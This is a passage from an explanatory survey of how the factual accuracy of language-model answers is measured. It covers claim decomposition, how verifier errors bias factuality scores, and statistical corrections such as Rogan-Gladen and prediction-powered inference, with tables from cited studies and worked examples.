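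A language model following FActScore's method split these into 1,169 sub-claims, and the researchers checked the results by hand. Three PhD students then labelled each sub-claim true, false or unverified, and marked the sentences in news articles that justified the label. All the articles were published within two days of the event, so that later reporting could not reveal the answer.

The language model Qwen3-14B then judged whether each whole claim was true or false. The researchers left out claims whose overall label was "unverified". When the model received only the claim and all its evidence, it had a macro F1 of 56.4 out of 100. In the other conditions it also received the sub-claims, and the researchers varied two things:

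- The evidence was either repeated, with the full set after every sub-claim, or matched, with only the sentences that the students had marked for that sub-claim.
- The labels on the sub-claims came from the students or from a program, or were absent.

| Labels on the sub-claims | Repeated evidence | Matched evidence |
|---|---|---|
| From the students | 58.7 | 62.7 |
| None | 58.1 | 54.9 |
| Predicted by Qwen3-14B | 43.4 | 59.6 |
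| Predicted by a graph neural network | 44.2 | 58.4 |

Splitting raised the score by 6.3 points with the students' labels and matched evidence. The model corrected about two earlier errors for each new one it made. With repeated evidence, the gain was only 2.3 points and could have been due to chance, according to a bootstrap test (which recalculates the difference on many random resamples of the claims).

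The 6.3-point gain is close to a best case, because the model received the correct verdict on every sub-claim. Without verdicts, matched evidence gave a slightly lower score than leaving the claim whole. With predicted verdicts, the score was slightly higher than for the whole claim, but people had still selected the evidence. The scores with predicted verdicts also come from a test set containing about a fifth of the sub-claims, so they are only roughly comparable with the others.

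Predicted labels with repeated evidence, the combination that needs no human work on the sub-claims, scored about 13 points below the unsplit claim, so using predicted labels can be worse than using none. Many systems search separately for each sub-claim, so they may do better, but only if the search finds the right passages.

Akhter and colleagues also tested two datasets that had neither labels nor matched evidence for the sub-claims. On MMM-Fact, which covers many subjects and supplies six to ten sources per claim, splitting lowered macro F1 from 75.5 to 68.8. On COVID-Fact, macro F1 fell from 73.7 to 72.5, a difference that could be due to chance. These results support their view that the main difficulty is finding the right evidence for each sub-claim, but they don't show that a fully automatic system can overcome it.

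One of the claims also shows why the verdict on a whole claim may differ from the verdicts on its parts. An early report of the 2015 Germanwings crash said that a jet carrying 148 people had crashed in southern France on its way from Barcelona to Düsseldorf. The students marked the number of people as false, since there were 150 on board, and the other three sub-claims as true. The whole claim is labeled "true" because the crash and its location mattered more than a small error in the number, so a rule that rejects any claim with a false part would mislabel it.

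### Abstentions and wrong labels

A program that can't settle a sub-claim can label it "unverified" or guess. Akhter and colleagues argue that abstaining does less harm. An "unverified" label lets the model decide from the evidence and the other sub-claims, whereas a wrong "false" label gives it a reason to reject a true claim.

Of the two labelling programs, the graph neural network, a small model that links a Twitter thread to news articles, abstained on 35% of sub-claims, and Qwen abstained on 16%. When they gave a verdict on a sub-claim that the students had labelled true or false, they were about equally accurate, at 62.5% for the graph network and 64.6% for Qwen. The graph network labelled 5% of sub-claims "false". Qwen labelled 24% "false", and only 28% of those labels were right.

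Overall, the graph network was much worse than Qwen at labelling sub-claims, with a macro F1 of 45.8 compared with 56.9. But with matched evidence, the score on whole claims was only 1.2 points lower with its labels than with Qwen's. This is consistent with the argument that abstentions do less damage, though the evidence is weak because the graph network's result varied widely between runs (a standard deviation of 12 points). Abstaining also leaves false sub-claims undetected. The network found only 4% of them, while Qwen found 31%.

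How much abstaining helps also depends on how the next step uses the abstention. In verdict prediction, a model can weigh an unsettled part against the rest of the claim, but an abstention lowers a two-label factual precision score just as much as a wrong "false" does.

### Fitting claims to the verifier

The best size for a claim may depend on the verifier. Lu, Ziems and colleagues (2025), in *Optimizing Decomposition for Optimal Claim Verification*, measured size as

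atomicity = log₂(number of facts in the claim)

A claim with one fact has an atomicity of 0, one with two facts has 1, and one with four has 2. The researchers merged and split claims from FActScore's biographies to produce versions of different sizes, and found that different verifiers were most confident at different sizes. A 7-billion-parameter Llama with retrieved evidence was most confident when a claim contained two facts. FActScore's instructions, which are meant to yield one fact per claim, therefore produced smaller claims than suited this verifier.

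Their method, DyDecomp, trains a small program to decide whether to split a claim in two, and then whether to split each part again. New sub-claims have no correct labels to learn from, so the program learns from the verifier's confidence:

confidence(c) = |P(true) − P(false)|

reward = average confidence in the new parts − confidence in the original claim

Confidence had a correlation of 0.88 with accuracy in the data, which makes it a reasonable substitute for accuracy. On average, DyDecomp improved accuracy by 12 percentage points over existing ways of splitting text.

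A later comparison was less favourable. In *Distill and Align Decomposition for Enhanced Claim Verification*, Magomere, Kochkina and colleagues (2026) trained a splitter called DAD, based on an 8-billion-parameter Llama model. It finds the checkable part of a sentence, resolves pronouns and other references, and then identifies links such as cause and time before splitting the sentence. Identifying these links should help with sentences like the one about Verrano's appointment. Training rewarded DAD for accurate verdicts from the verifier, correct formatting, and well-formed claims, which another language model judged against a checklist.

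The table gives averages over six test settings, from single sentences to long chatbot answers.

| Splitting method | Sub-claims per text | Macro F1 |
|---|---|---|
| FActScore's instructions | 22.9 | 65.5 |
| VeriScore's instructions | 8.3 | 69.8 |
| DyDecomp | 1.7 | 65.9 |
| DAD's instructions, without training | 7.8 | 69.2 |
| DAD's instructions, with a 405-billion-parameter model | 8.7 | 71.1 |
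| DAD | 8.1 | 71.8 |

The methods that split the most and the least had the lowest scores. DyDecomp left most texts nearly whole, and on a set of long answers from Microsoft Copilot it identified only 8% of the unsupported ones. This may be partly because it worked on complete answers, while the other methods started from separate sentences.

Training only on the verifier's feedback led Magomere and colleagues' model to produce fewer, larger claims. Its macro F1 on FELM, a dataset of ChatGPT answers, fell from 68.6 before training to 64.9. Adding the other rewards and example splits from a larger model raised it only to 67.2. A splitter trained for one verifier and one kind of text may therefore do worse elsewhere. The comparison also includes no system that judges each text whole, so it shows which ways of splitting work better but not whether splitting is better than not splitting.

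Small verifiers may have more to gain from splitting. Oukelmoun, Semmar and De Chalendar (2026), in *Decomposed Entailment for Factuality Checking and Hallucination Detection*, built a system called HallDetect whose verifier has only 435 million parameters. HallDetect splits the response into claims, cuts the source document into chunks of several sizes and scores each claim as

score(c) = highest P(supports) − highest P(contradicts)

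The two probabilities may come from different chunks. If any claim scores zero or less, HallDetect flags the whole response. It beat other methods with similar computing resources on three of four benchmarks, but splitting the text was not the only difference between it and those methods.

Splitting can also help when there is no outside evidence. Bouchard, Chauhan and colleagues (2026), in *Fine-Grained Uncertainty Quantification for Long-Form Language Model Outputs*, had models answer the same question several times and measured how consistently the other answers agreed with each part of the first. Low agreement suggests an error. Scoring individual claims generally worked better than scoring sentences, probably because a sentence can combine a fact that every answer repeats with a detail that appears in only one.

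### Splitting the answer or the reference

When a correct reference answer is available, a judge can split the reference into claims instead. *Atomic and Holistic LLM Judges for Reference-Grounded Support Labels* (Zhang, 2026) compared four similarly detailed sets of instructions for LLM judges. Each judge was given a question, a reference answer and a candidate answer, and labeled the candidate supported, partially supported or unsupported. A correct candidate that left out part of the reference counted as partially supported.

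The questions came from three datasets. TruthfulQA covers common misconceptions, ASQA has ambiguous questions with more than one right answer, and QAMPARI asks for lists. Each dataset supplied 200 questions, and each question had two candidate answers. One was an exact copy of the reference. The other was a wrong answer in TruthfulQA and half of the correct answers in ASQA and QAMPARI. The table shows the accuracy of GPT-4.1 as the judge.

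| Instructions | TruthfulQA | ASQA | QAMPARI | Tokens per ASQA judgement |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Split the candidate and check each claim | 97.8% | 56.5% | 92.8% | 475 |
| Judge the candidate as a whole | 96.8% | 72.0% | 99.8% | 410 |
| Split the reference and check what the candidate covers | 97.3% | 93.3% | 99.5% | 526 |
| Split both | 98.0% | 80.3% | 98.8% | 701 |

Splitting the candidate did worst on ASQA because the partial answers contain no errors. GPT-4.1 recognised only 16% of them as partial when it split the candidate, compared with 87% when it split the reference. All four models that Zhang tested did better on ASQA when they judged the candidate whole than when they split it. On a smaller sample, this gap remained even when the splitting instructions asked about completeness.

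On TruthfulQA, where the wrong answers contradict the reference, splitting the candidate answer into claims worked at least as well as judging it whole for all four models, and the advantage was statistically significant for two. Zhang hypothesizes that checking claims one by one makes contradictions easier to notice.

The ranking also depends on what the label means. Zhang labelled 60 of the candidates by hand and considered nine of the ASQA half-answers fully supported, because what they did state was correct. One gave the date the 13th Amendment to the US Constitution was ratified but not the date Congress passed it. By these labels, GPT-4.1 was right 54 times when it split the candidate, 53 times when it judged it whole and 51 times when it split the reference, which reverses the order under the original labels for the same 60 answers. These differences are tiny and rest on one person's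 labels, but they follow from what each method measures. Splitting the candidate tests precision, while splitting the reference tests recall, as FactRBench and AVeriTeC's evidence score do.

### Audits of the splitting step

You can't tell from a wrong final score whether the splitter or the verifier caused it, so some researchers have checked the extracted claims by hand. For *VetScore* (2026), a method for scoring answers to veterinary questions, researchers examined 120 randomly chosen text segments and found problems in 11 (9%). The meaning had shifted slightly in five, three were not fully split, two contained an unresolved reference such as a pronoun, and one produced uninformative claims. They found no invented or missing claims.

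They then corrected the faulty splits and reran the verifier. The score changed by an average of 0.07 for the faulty segments and 0.006 across all 120 segments. Errors at this rate would matter little for an overall score, but they could still change the verdict on a particular sentence.

VeriFact found more serious faults in SAFE's claims, including about one missed link between sentences per answer. The two audits used different splitters and subjects. VetScore may also have found no omissions partly because it audited segments separately, which makes an audit less likely to catch a lost connection between segments.

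People and programs also split text to different degrees. In *Factcheck-Bench* (2023), ChatGPT and human annotators produced different numbers of claims for 66 of 277 sentences, with ChatGPT producing more for 48 and fewer for 18. Where the numbers matched, the wording was very similar, with a word overlap of 0.88. A different number of claims changes the denominator of a factual precision score, even when neither split is wrong.

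Magomere and colleagues compared several methods of splitting text into claims, and three of the researchers judged the claims from 429 sentences without knowing which method had produced them. FActScore's claims covered the original sentences about as completely as those of DAD and VeriScore, but they overlapped with each other so much that their uniqueness score was close to zero. Some were also trivial, such as a statement that a date is a date.

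### Ways to keep the context

Rewriting each claim so that it makes sense on its own restores lost context, but it can also add new facts to check. *DnDScore* (Wanner, Van Durme and Dredze, 2024) gives the example of "He was a director", which a program might rewrite as "Quentin Tarantino was an influential 1930s director". Tarantino is a director, but the rewritten claim is false because he did not work in the 1930s.

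DnDScore gives the verifier both versions, with the short claim as the statement to judge and the rewritten one as context. In one case, the short claim was that Fuerza Guerrera had begun his wrestling career, and the rewriting step wrongly added another wrestler's name as an alias. The verifier rejected the rewritten claim when judging it directly, but accepted the short claim when the rewritten one was only context.

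Wanner and colleagues tested DnDScore on biographies by 12 language models. With a single program for splitting and rewriting, the average score was 35.9% for the short claims alone, 47.7% for the rewritten claims alone and 51.6% for DnDScore. DnDScore changed about 17% of the verdicts on the short claims alone, nearly all from false to true, so missing context had probably caused many correct claims to fail. But the claims had no human labels, so we don't know how many of the new verdicts are right.

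The average score for the same biographies ranged from 33.0% to 61.5%, depending on the combination of splitting, rewriting and judging methods. Scores for two generators are therefore hard to compare if the evaluators prepared the claims differently.

TriQua keeps the context by attaching it to a central fact. From the sentence "As of 2026, France has a population of 64.5 million excluding overseas departments", it extracts the fact that France has a population of 64.5 million and adds two qualifiers, the year and the exclusion. The verifier receives all three together but marks which of them are wrong. If only the year is wrong, the sentence scores two out of three, whereas VeriScore would treat the sentence as one claim and give it zero.

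Liu, Thoma and Rettinger compared TriQua with VeriScore and with RefChecker, which splits text into simple triples of subject, relation and object. On 157 ChatGPT biographies, TriQua's scores were the closest to human scores, with an average error of 8.2 percentage points using Qwen3.5-397B, compared with 8.5 for RefChecker and 9.0 for VeriScore. When they counted each fact and its qualifiers as one claim, TriQua's error rose to 9.2 points. TriQua's advantage is small, but most of it seems to come from giving partial credit.

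When the evidence was supplied, judging a short claim whole worked better than splitting it. The same model had an F1 of 86.2 without splitting, 85.9 with TriQua and 83.6 with VeriScore. With a smaller Qwen model, judging the claim whole beat TriQua by about four points. TriQua rejected more correct claims because one doubtful part was enough to fail the whole claim. A capable verifier that already has the right evidence may gain nothing from splitting a short claim.

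ElementCheck is designed to split a sentence only when splitting should help the check. It draws a graph of the people, places and things in the sentence and the factual links between them. If the graph is connected and no two items are more than three links apart, the verifier judges the sentence whole. Otherwise it judges each link separately, with the full sentence as context. When the evidence doesn't show whether a link is correct, ElementCheck writes a new claim about that part of the sentence and searches again.

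Wang and colleagues tested these steps with GPT-4o-mini. Without the graph, the second search raised the share of unsupported sentences that ElementCheck caught from 16% to 52%, but lowered the share of supported sentences it accepted from 95% to 89%. Retrieving more evidence in the first search did not have this effect. Adding the graph then reduced the share of sentences that went through a second check from 59% to 21% without lowering balanced accuracy.

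But the graph itself adds little accuracy. In a separate test, the researchers sent the same share of sentences for detailed checking but chose them by length, by the number of items they mentioned or at random. Balanced accuracy was between 65.1% and 65.7%, compared with 66.1% for the graph. Most of the benefit seems to come from the targeted second search.

On the sentences both methods covered, ElementCheck was also better than VeriScore at distinguishing supported, refuted and unsettled ones, with a balanced accuracy of 57.1% against 51.8%. It had no advantage with only two labels. The improvement is therefore more useful for verdict prediction, which usually needs the third label, than for a factual precision score.

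### When to split

Evaluating the factuality of long answers requires splitting them, but sentences may be small enough if most contain one or two facts. Smaller claims are more useful when sentences mix correct and incorrect details, provided the splitter keeps names, conditions and links. Evaluators comparing generators should use the same splitter for all of them and remove duplicate claims. To penalise omissions, they also need to split a reference answer.

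In verdict prediction, it is sensible to start by judging the claim whole, particularly if it is short and the verifier is a strong model that already has the evidence. Splitting is more promising when different parts of a claim need evidence from different documents and the system can find the right passages for each part. It also helps if the verifier can leave a part unsettled. The final step should use the original claim as well as the verdicts on its parts. Otherwise it can't detect that Verrano's guide came too late to explain her appointment, or determine that two missing passengers don't make the report of a crash false.

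## Whether a more accurate verifier gives a more accurate score

A factuality score adds up many verdicts, so a verifier can make mistakes and still give the right score. If it rejects 50 correct claims and accepts 50 incorrect ones, the mistakes cancel out. A verifier that makes fewer mistakes can give a less accurate score if most of them are of the same kind.

### FActScore's comparison of verifiers

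Min and colleagues found this in 2023, when they looked for an automatic replacement for their human fact-checkers. One of their verifiers used ChatGPT to judge whether a claim was true or false, given five Wikipedia passages. Another used a small LLaMA model in the same way. A third added a second check to LLaMA, in which another program hid each word of the claim in turn and used Wikipedia text to estimate how likely the hidden word was. It accepted a claim only if the claim passed both checks.

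The table compares the resulting scores with the human ones. F1 measures how well each verifier identified the individual claims that Wikipedia didn't support.

| | InstructGPT's biographies | ChatGPT's biographies | PerplexityAI's biographies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score from human verdicts | 42.5% | 58.3% | 71.5% |
| Score from ChatGPT | 47.6% | 65.1% | 72.3% |
| Score from LLaMA | 56.6% | 75.4% | 71.6% |
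| Score from LLaMA with the second check | 41.1% | 58.7% | 61.6% |
| F1 of ChatGPT | 87.5 | 80.2 | 65.8 |
| F1 of LLaMA | 78.7 | 61.9 | 51.1 |
| F1 of LLaMA with the second check | 83.2 | 70.5 | 53.3 |

ChatGPT judged individual claims most accurately for all three generators. But LLaMA with the second check came closer to the human score for two of them, with errors of 1.4 and 0.4 percentage points, compared with 5.1 and 6.8 for ChatGPT. ChatGPT's mistakes were mostly unsupported claims that it accepted, which raised its scores. LLaMA with the second check made more mistakes, but they went in both directions and mostly cancelled out.

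On PerplexityAI's biographies, ChatGPT's estimate of the score was off by 0.8 points and the combined verifier's by 9.9. LLaMA alone had the lowest F1 in the table for these biographies, but its estimate was almost exactly right. Adding the second check improved LLaMA's verdicts slightly but made its estimate much worse, because a second check can only turn acceptances into rejections, which lowers the score.

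Guessing can do well on this measure. A program that accepted half of all claims at random would give every generator a score of 50%. For ChatGPT's biographies, that score is 8.3 points from the human one, while LLaMA alone as the verifier was 17.1 points off.

The two best verifiers agreed on the order of the generators, and their scores had a correlation of 0.99 across biographies by 12 language models and by people. Min and colleagues recommend running both on a new generator, but two verifiers can produce the same ranking even when both give scores that are too high or too low.

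### How verdicts become a score

A verifier's sensitivity, q1, is the share of correct claims that it accepts. Its specificity, q0, is the share of incorrect claims that it rejects. Let θ be the true share of correct claims in a generator's text. The verifier then accepts q1 × θ of all claims rightly and (1 − q0) × (1 − θ) wrongly, so the score it reports is

p = q1·θ + (1 − q0)(1 − θ)

Suppose two hypothetical verifiers both check 1,000 claims by a generator that is right 90% of the time. Verifier A has a sensitivity of 95% and a specificity of 60%, and verifier B has a sensitivity of 99% and a specificity of 50%.

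| | Verifier A | Verifier B |
|---|---|---|
| Correct claims wrongly rejected, of 900 | 45 | 9 |
| Incorrect claims wrongly accepted, of 100 | 40 | 50 |
| Accuracy | 91.5% | 94.1% |
| Reported score | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| Rejections that are right | 60 of 105 (57%) | 50 of 59 (85%) |

B is more accurate, but A's score is closer to the true 90%. A wrongly rejects about as many claims as it wrongly accepts, while B's mistakes are mostly wrong acceptances. (B's accuracy and score are equal only because its specificity is exactly 50%.)

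B would still be better for a reader who wants to know which statements to distrust, because nearly half of the claims A flags as incorrect are correct. However, A catches ten more of the incorrect claims than B.

A's advantage also depends on the generator. The table shows what each verifier reports at different true rates.

| True share of correct claims | Verifier A reports | Verifier B reports |
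|---|---|---|
| 60% | 73.0% | 79.4% |
| 90% | 89.5% | 94.1% |
| 97% | 93.4% | 97.5% |

When 60% of the claims are correct, A wrongly accepts 160 in every 1,000 and wrongly rejects only 30, so its mistakes no longer cancel out. When 97% are correct, there are few incorrect claims for A to accept, and its wrong rejections lower its score below the generator's true accuracy. B's score is now closer to that accuracy than A's.

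Lee, Zeng and colleagues (2026), in *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations*, give the true rate at which the mistakes cancel exactly:

θ* = (1 − q0) / ((1 − q0) + (1 − q1))

The score is too high for generators below this rate and too low for those above it. The rate is 88.9% for A and 98.0% for B. As generators improve, an unchanged verifier can therefore go from overrating them to underrating them.

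The score can be far off even when a verifier is good at telling supported claims from unsupported ones. *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat, 2026) used the language model Qwen-2.5-32B to check claims against the documents given to the generator, and compared its verdicts on 6,921 claims with human annotations. According to the annotations, 82.6% of the claims were supported, but the verifier accepted only 62.7%. It caught 86% of the unsupported claims and wrongly rejected 27% of the supported ones.

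This verifier gives each claim a probability of being supported and accepts it at 0.5 or above. Given a random supported claim and a random unsupported one, it assigns the supported claim the higher probability about 88% of the time. The error in the score comes mainly from the cut-off. Lowering the cut-off to 0.1 would raise the score to 70.4%, and raising it to 0.9 would lower the score to 52.1%. The answers came from a set that another program had flagged as suspicious, and claims were matched to annotations only approximately, so the error may differ on ordinary text.

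### Verifiers for comparing generators

An evaluator who only wants to know which of two generators is more factual doesn't need the exact level. If the verifier has the same sensitivity and specificity on both, the formula gives

measured difference = (q1 + q0 − 1) × true difference

The factor in brackets is Youden's J, a statistic from medical testing. It is 1 for a perfect verifier and 0 for one that guesses. Verifier A has a J of 0.55 and verifier B has 0.49, so a true difference of 30 points appears as 16.5 points with A and 14.7 with B. Larger measured differences are easier to distinguish from chance.

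*Balanced Accuracy* (Collot, Fraser and colleagues, 2025) therefore argues that evaluators should choose a verifier by J, or by balanced accuracy, which ranks verifiers in the same order. It describes two judges that checked 1,000 responses for policy violations, 83 of which were violations. One judge had an accuracy of 90% and a J of 0.49, and the other had 85% and 0.61. Accuracy, F1 and macro F1 were all higher for the judge with the lower J, because that judge did better on the harmless responses, which made up most of the sample.

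They also simulated 100,000 choices among three judges that each ranked five models. Choosing by balanced accuracy identified the best judge 75% of the time, compared with 71% for macro F1, 68% for accuracy and 62% for F1.

A verifier with a higher J doesn't always give a more accurate score. A program that accepts 90% of claims at random has a J of 0 and gives every generator a score of 90%, which is correct for a generator that is right 90% of the time.

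Mulakkayala and colleagues give an example of how judges can shrink a measured difference. They deleted the claims that their verifier had rejected, then used three language models to check which of the 916 answers still contained unsupported material. The measured improvement was 39 percentage points with Qwen as the judge, 26 with Llama and 4 with Gemma. Gemma flagged about 95% of the answers even after the deletions, so it could register little change. No human labels exist for the edited answers, so the true improvement is unknown.

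The simulation by Collot and colleagues also assumes that a judge makes the same kinds of mistakes on every model, but FActScore's results suggest otherwise. Since J can't exceed 1, a verifier with fixed error rates can't exaggerate the difference between two models. Yet the human scores for InstructGPT and ChatGPT were 15.8 points apart, while the gap was 17.5 points when ChatGPT was the verifier and 17.6 when the verifier was LLaMA with the second check. Differences in how people and programs split the biographies may have contributed, but the verifiers' error rates probably varied between generators.

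### Correcting the score

If an evaluator knows a verifier's sensitivity and specificity, the formula for p can be solved for θ:

θ = (p + q0 − 1) / (q0 + q1 − 1)

Walter Rogan and Beth Gladen published this correction in 1978 for estimating how common a disease is from an imperfect screening test. It recovers both true rates from the scores of the two invented verifiers:

| True rate | From verifier A | From verifier B |
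|---|---|---|
| 90% | (0.895 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.90 | (0.941 − 0.50) / 0.49 = 0.90 |
| 60% | (0.730 − 0.40) / 0.55 = 0.60 | (0.794 − 0.50) / 0.49 = 0.60 |

The evaluator has to estimate q1 and q0 from calibration labels, which are people's judgments of a sample of claims. The evaluator runs the verifier on the same claims, then estimates its sensitivity from the claims people judged correct and its specificity from the ones they judged incorrect.

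A good generator makes few incorrect claims. A random sample of 200 claims from a generator that is right 90% of the time will contain only about 20 incorrect ones. If the verifier rejects 12 of those, its estimated specificity is 60%, but the true figure could plausibly be from about 39% to 78%. Lee and colleagues suggest labelling a small pilot sample first, then choosing how many correct and incorrect claims to include in the rest. This requires a supply of claims that are likely to be wrong, such as an existing set of labelled errors.

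The correction works even if the calibration claims have a different share of errors from the text being scored, as long as the verifier recognises correct claims equally well in both sets, and does the same for incorrect claims. Lee and colleagues simulated a verifier with a sensitivity of 90% and a specificity of 70%, using 1,000 test items and 200 calibration labels. The usual 95% confidence interval around the raw score almost never contained the true rate, except near the point where the verifier's two kinds of mistake cancel out. The interval around the corrected score contained it about 95% of the time.

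### The cost in precision

The correction removes bias, but it divides by J, which magnifies random error. A one-point error in the raw score becomes 1.8 points after correction with verifier A, and would become ten points with a J of 0.1. The corrected score can exceed 100%.

Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, compared the Rogan-Gladen correction with prediction-powered inference, a method that doesn't estimate sensitivity or specificity. It takes the verifier's score on the unlabelled claims and subtracts the verifier's average error on the labelled ones:

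estimate = p − (verifier's score on the labelled claims − human score on the same claims)

A refined version, PPI++, starts from the human score on the labelled claims and adjusts it by a weighted difference:

estimate = human score + λ × (verifier's score on unlabelled claims − its score on labelled claims)

The weight λ depends on how closely the verifier's verdicts follow the human ones. If the two are barely related, λ is close to zero and the estimate relies almost entirely on the human labels.

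Chen and colleagues proved that, in large samples, prediction-powered inference has lower variance than the Rogan-Gladen correction unless the verifier is perfect. The table applies their formulas to verifier A and a generator that is right 90% of the time. It assumes 200 randomly chosen human labels, unlimited automatic verdicts and independent claims.

| Method | 95% margin of error, in percentage points |
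|---|---|
| Human labels alone | ±4.2 |
| Rogan-Gladen correction | ±6.5 |
| Prediction-powered inference | ±4.0 |
| PPI++ | ±3.5 |

Here, the evaluator would get a better estimate from the human labels alone than from the Rogan-Gladen correction. Even PPI++ improves only modestly on the human labels. The real margins of error would be wider if the labelled claims came from a few texts, since claims in the same text tend to be right or wrong together.

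Lee and colleagues worked out when their corrected score beats human labels alone. If sensitivity and specificity are equal, the correction never helps unless both are above about 85%, and when the true rate is 90%, both must be above about 93%. None of the seven language models they tested as judges met the condition on Chatbot Arena, where people choose the better of two answers. GPT-4.1-mini met it on AlpacaEval, another benchmark.

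Chen and colleagues also tested the methods on Chatbot Arena, labelling only 10% of the 414 to 494 comparisons. The Rogan-Gladen intervals for a model's win rate were 76 to 96 percentage points wide. The PPI++ intervals were 27 to 30 points wide and contained the true rate about as often as they should. The judges in this test were poor, with J between 0.14 and 0.46. A good factual verifier would produce much narrower intervals.

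The disadvantage of prediction-powered inference is that its labels must represent the text being scored. Verifier A's score is 0.5 points too low on the generator that is right 90% of the time. Adding the same 0.5 points to A's score for the generator that is right 60% of the time would give an estimate of 73.5%. The Rogan-Gladen correction would still give 60% if A's sensitivity and specificity were the same for both generators.

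### Two generators with one set of labels

The Rogan-Gladen correction can carry over between generators, so an evaluator might estimate the verifier's error rates on labeled claims from one generator and reuse them for another. This saves money on labeling, but a small difference in the verifier's error rates between the two generators can cause a large error in the corrected score.

Suppose that verifier A accepts 95% of one generator's correct claims but only 90% of another's, perhaps because the second generator words them less clearly. For both generators, 90% of claims are correct and A's specificity is 60%. The raw scores are 89.5% and 85.0%. If the evaluator corrects both scores for verifier error using the rates measured on the first generator, they become 90.0% and 81.8%. The correction widens the gap from 4.5 to 8.2 points, even though the generators are equally accurate.

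Fiedler (2026), in *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation*, derives the general formula for this error:

bias = (θ × Δq1 − (1 − θ) × Δq0) / J

Here θ is the true rate for the unlabelled generator, Δq1 and Δq0 are the verifier's sensitivity and specificity on that generator minus those on the labelled generator, and J is the value for the labelled generator. In the example, the bias is 0.9 × (−0.05) / 0.55, or −8.2 percentage points.

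Fiedler tested the problem on multiple-choice questions, where an answer key gave the true accuracy. The language model Mistral Large judged the reasoning of two smaller models, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 7B, without seeing their final answers. On biology questions, Gemma was 4.8 points more accurate than Qwen. The table shows what each method estimated.

| Method | Gemma minus Qwen, in points | 95% interval |
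|---|---|---|
| Raw verdicts | −12.7 | −17.3 to −7.9 |
| Rogan-Gladen, Qwen's labels for both | −33.0 | −49.3 to −19.4 |
| Rogan-Gladen, separate labels | −0.2 | −63.5 to +52.8 |
| PPI++, separate labels | +14.9 | +5.9 to +23.7 |

The judge accepted 98.8% of Qwen's correct answers but only 74.6% of Gemma's. Raw verdicts therefore put the wrong model ahead, and correcting them with shared labels made the error much larger. Separate labels removed most of the bias but left an interval too wide to be useful. PPI++ got the direction right but exaggerated the difference, and its interval missed the true value.

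A comparison can also be right by luck. On law questions, the same judge's raw verdicts put Gemma 2.5 points ahead, close to the true gap of 2.6. But the judge rated the two models at 72.3% and 69.8%, when their real accuracies were 33.4% and 30.8%. The gap was still accurate because the two errors were nearly equal and cancelled out.

Fiedler recommends measuring J separately for each generator before sharing labels, and reporting the difference with a confidence interval. A clear difference is a reason not to share labels, but failing to find one is weaker evidence that sharing is safe. On mathematics questions, the data didn't show a clear difference in J, but shared labels still put Gemma 8.9 points behind when it was really 0.3 points ahead. These experiments used answers to exam questions, so the size of the errors may be different for factual claims, but the formula applies to both.

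### From claims to whole texts

Even a perfectly measured share of correct claims doesn't show how many texts are free of errors. If a generator has a factual precision of 97% and each text contains 30 independent claims, only about 40% of its texts would be free of errors (0.97³⁰).

When texts are long, a drop in the share of incorrect claims also produces a proportionally smaller drop in the share of texts with an error, especially when errors are common. If the share of incorrect claims falls by a third, from 6% to 4%, the share of 30-claim texts with an error falls by only about a sixth, from 84% to 71%.

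This may explain two figures in OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-5.4*, from March 2026. Compared with GPT-5.2, GPT-5.4's claims were 33% less likely to be false, but its responses were only 18% less likely to contain any error. OpenAI used prompts on which users had flagged factual errors, so mistakes were probably common. GPT-5.4 may also have written longer answers, or removed several errors from some responses without removing all of them.

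Real errors are correlated. In the biographies that Min and colleagues studied, they were more common in texts about little-known people and towards the end of each text. If a model confuses Tilda Verrano with another botanist, it may get her university, speciality and book all wrong.

When errors cluster in some texts, more texts are free of errors for the same overall share of correct claims. Suppose that 90% of a generator's texts are about familiar subjects, with 99% of their claims right, and 10% are about obscure subjects, with 79% right. Overall, 97% of claims are right. About 67% of 30-claim texts would be free of errors, compared with 40% if every claim had the same chance of being right. But nearly all the texts about obscure subjects would contain a mistake, and someone who asks about those subjects could not tell this from the 97% average.

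OpenAI's 2025 figures for ChatGPT traffic are also well below what would be expected under independence. The middle column below is calculated from the average number of claims per response.

| Model | Incorrect claims | Responses with any error, if errors were independent | Responses with a major incorrect claim |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 (thinking) | 4.5% | 29% | 4.8% |
| GPT-5 (main) | 9.6% | 48% | 11.6% |
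| o3 | 12.7% | 70% | 22.0% |
| GPT-4o | 12.9% | 66% | 20.6% |

Clustering can explain only part of the gap, because the last column leaves out minor errors. We can't tell from the figures how much each factor contributes, but they show that the claim rate can't be converted directly into a response rate, even for models whose answers average fewer than ten claims.

The verifier's mistakes also accumulate over a text. Suppose again that a generator writes 30 independent claims per text and is right on 97% of them, so 40% of its texts have no errors. If the verifier's mistakes are also independent, verifier A would accept every claim in only 13% of the texts, and verifier B would do so in 47%. A's score is less than four points too low for individual claims but 27 points too low for whole texts.

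Mulakkayala and colleagues' repair system edited 83.5% of the flagged answers that human annotators considered free of unsupported material, because wrongly rejecting one claim was enough to trigger an edit. An evaluator who wants to know how often whole answers are right should therefore have people label a sample of whole answers, and check the verifier against those labels as well as against labels on single claims.

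## What it means when a claim is marked unsupported

A verifier may mark a claim "unsupported" because the claim is false, because the evidence source doesn't cover it, or because the verifier missed or misjudged the evidence. The table lists six causes, with examples based on the biography of Tilda Verrano.

| Cause | Example | What would help |
|---|---|---|
| The claim is false | The field guide appeared in 1963, not 1958 | A more accurate generator |
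| The source doesn't cover it | The encyclopedia never mentions bees | A broader source |
| The search missed the passage | Only the article on the botanical garden names its directors, and the search doesn't return that article | A better search |
| The verifier misjudged the passage | The article states that she "read botany at Padua", and the verifier finds no mention of her studying there | A better verifier |
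| Sources conflict | The encyclopedia dates the guide to 1963 and a library catalogue dates it to 1958 | A decision about which source to trust |
| The claim is ambiguous | "Italian" could refer to her citizenship or her first language | A more precise claim |

A claim may be marked unsupported because it is false, or because the evaluator's tools missed or misjudged a relevant passage. All of these lower the generator's score equally, but only a false claim is clearly a factual error by the generator.

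### What the labels keep apart

A two-label score merges all six causes. If the evaluator counts contradicted claims separately, the two counts set limits on the true share of correct claims:

share supported ≤ true share correct ≤ 1 − share contradicted

If the encyclopedia is accurate and every verdict is right, between 70% and 90% of Verrano's ten claims are true, because the encyclopedia supports seven and contradicts one. Under the same conditions, the range can be much wider. In Song and colleagues' sample of model-written claims, 55% were supported and about 3% contradicted, so the true share could be between 55% and 97%. A score that uses only two labels, supported and unsupported, gives only the lower limit.

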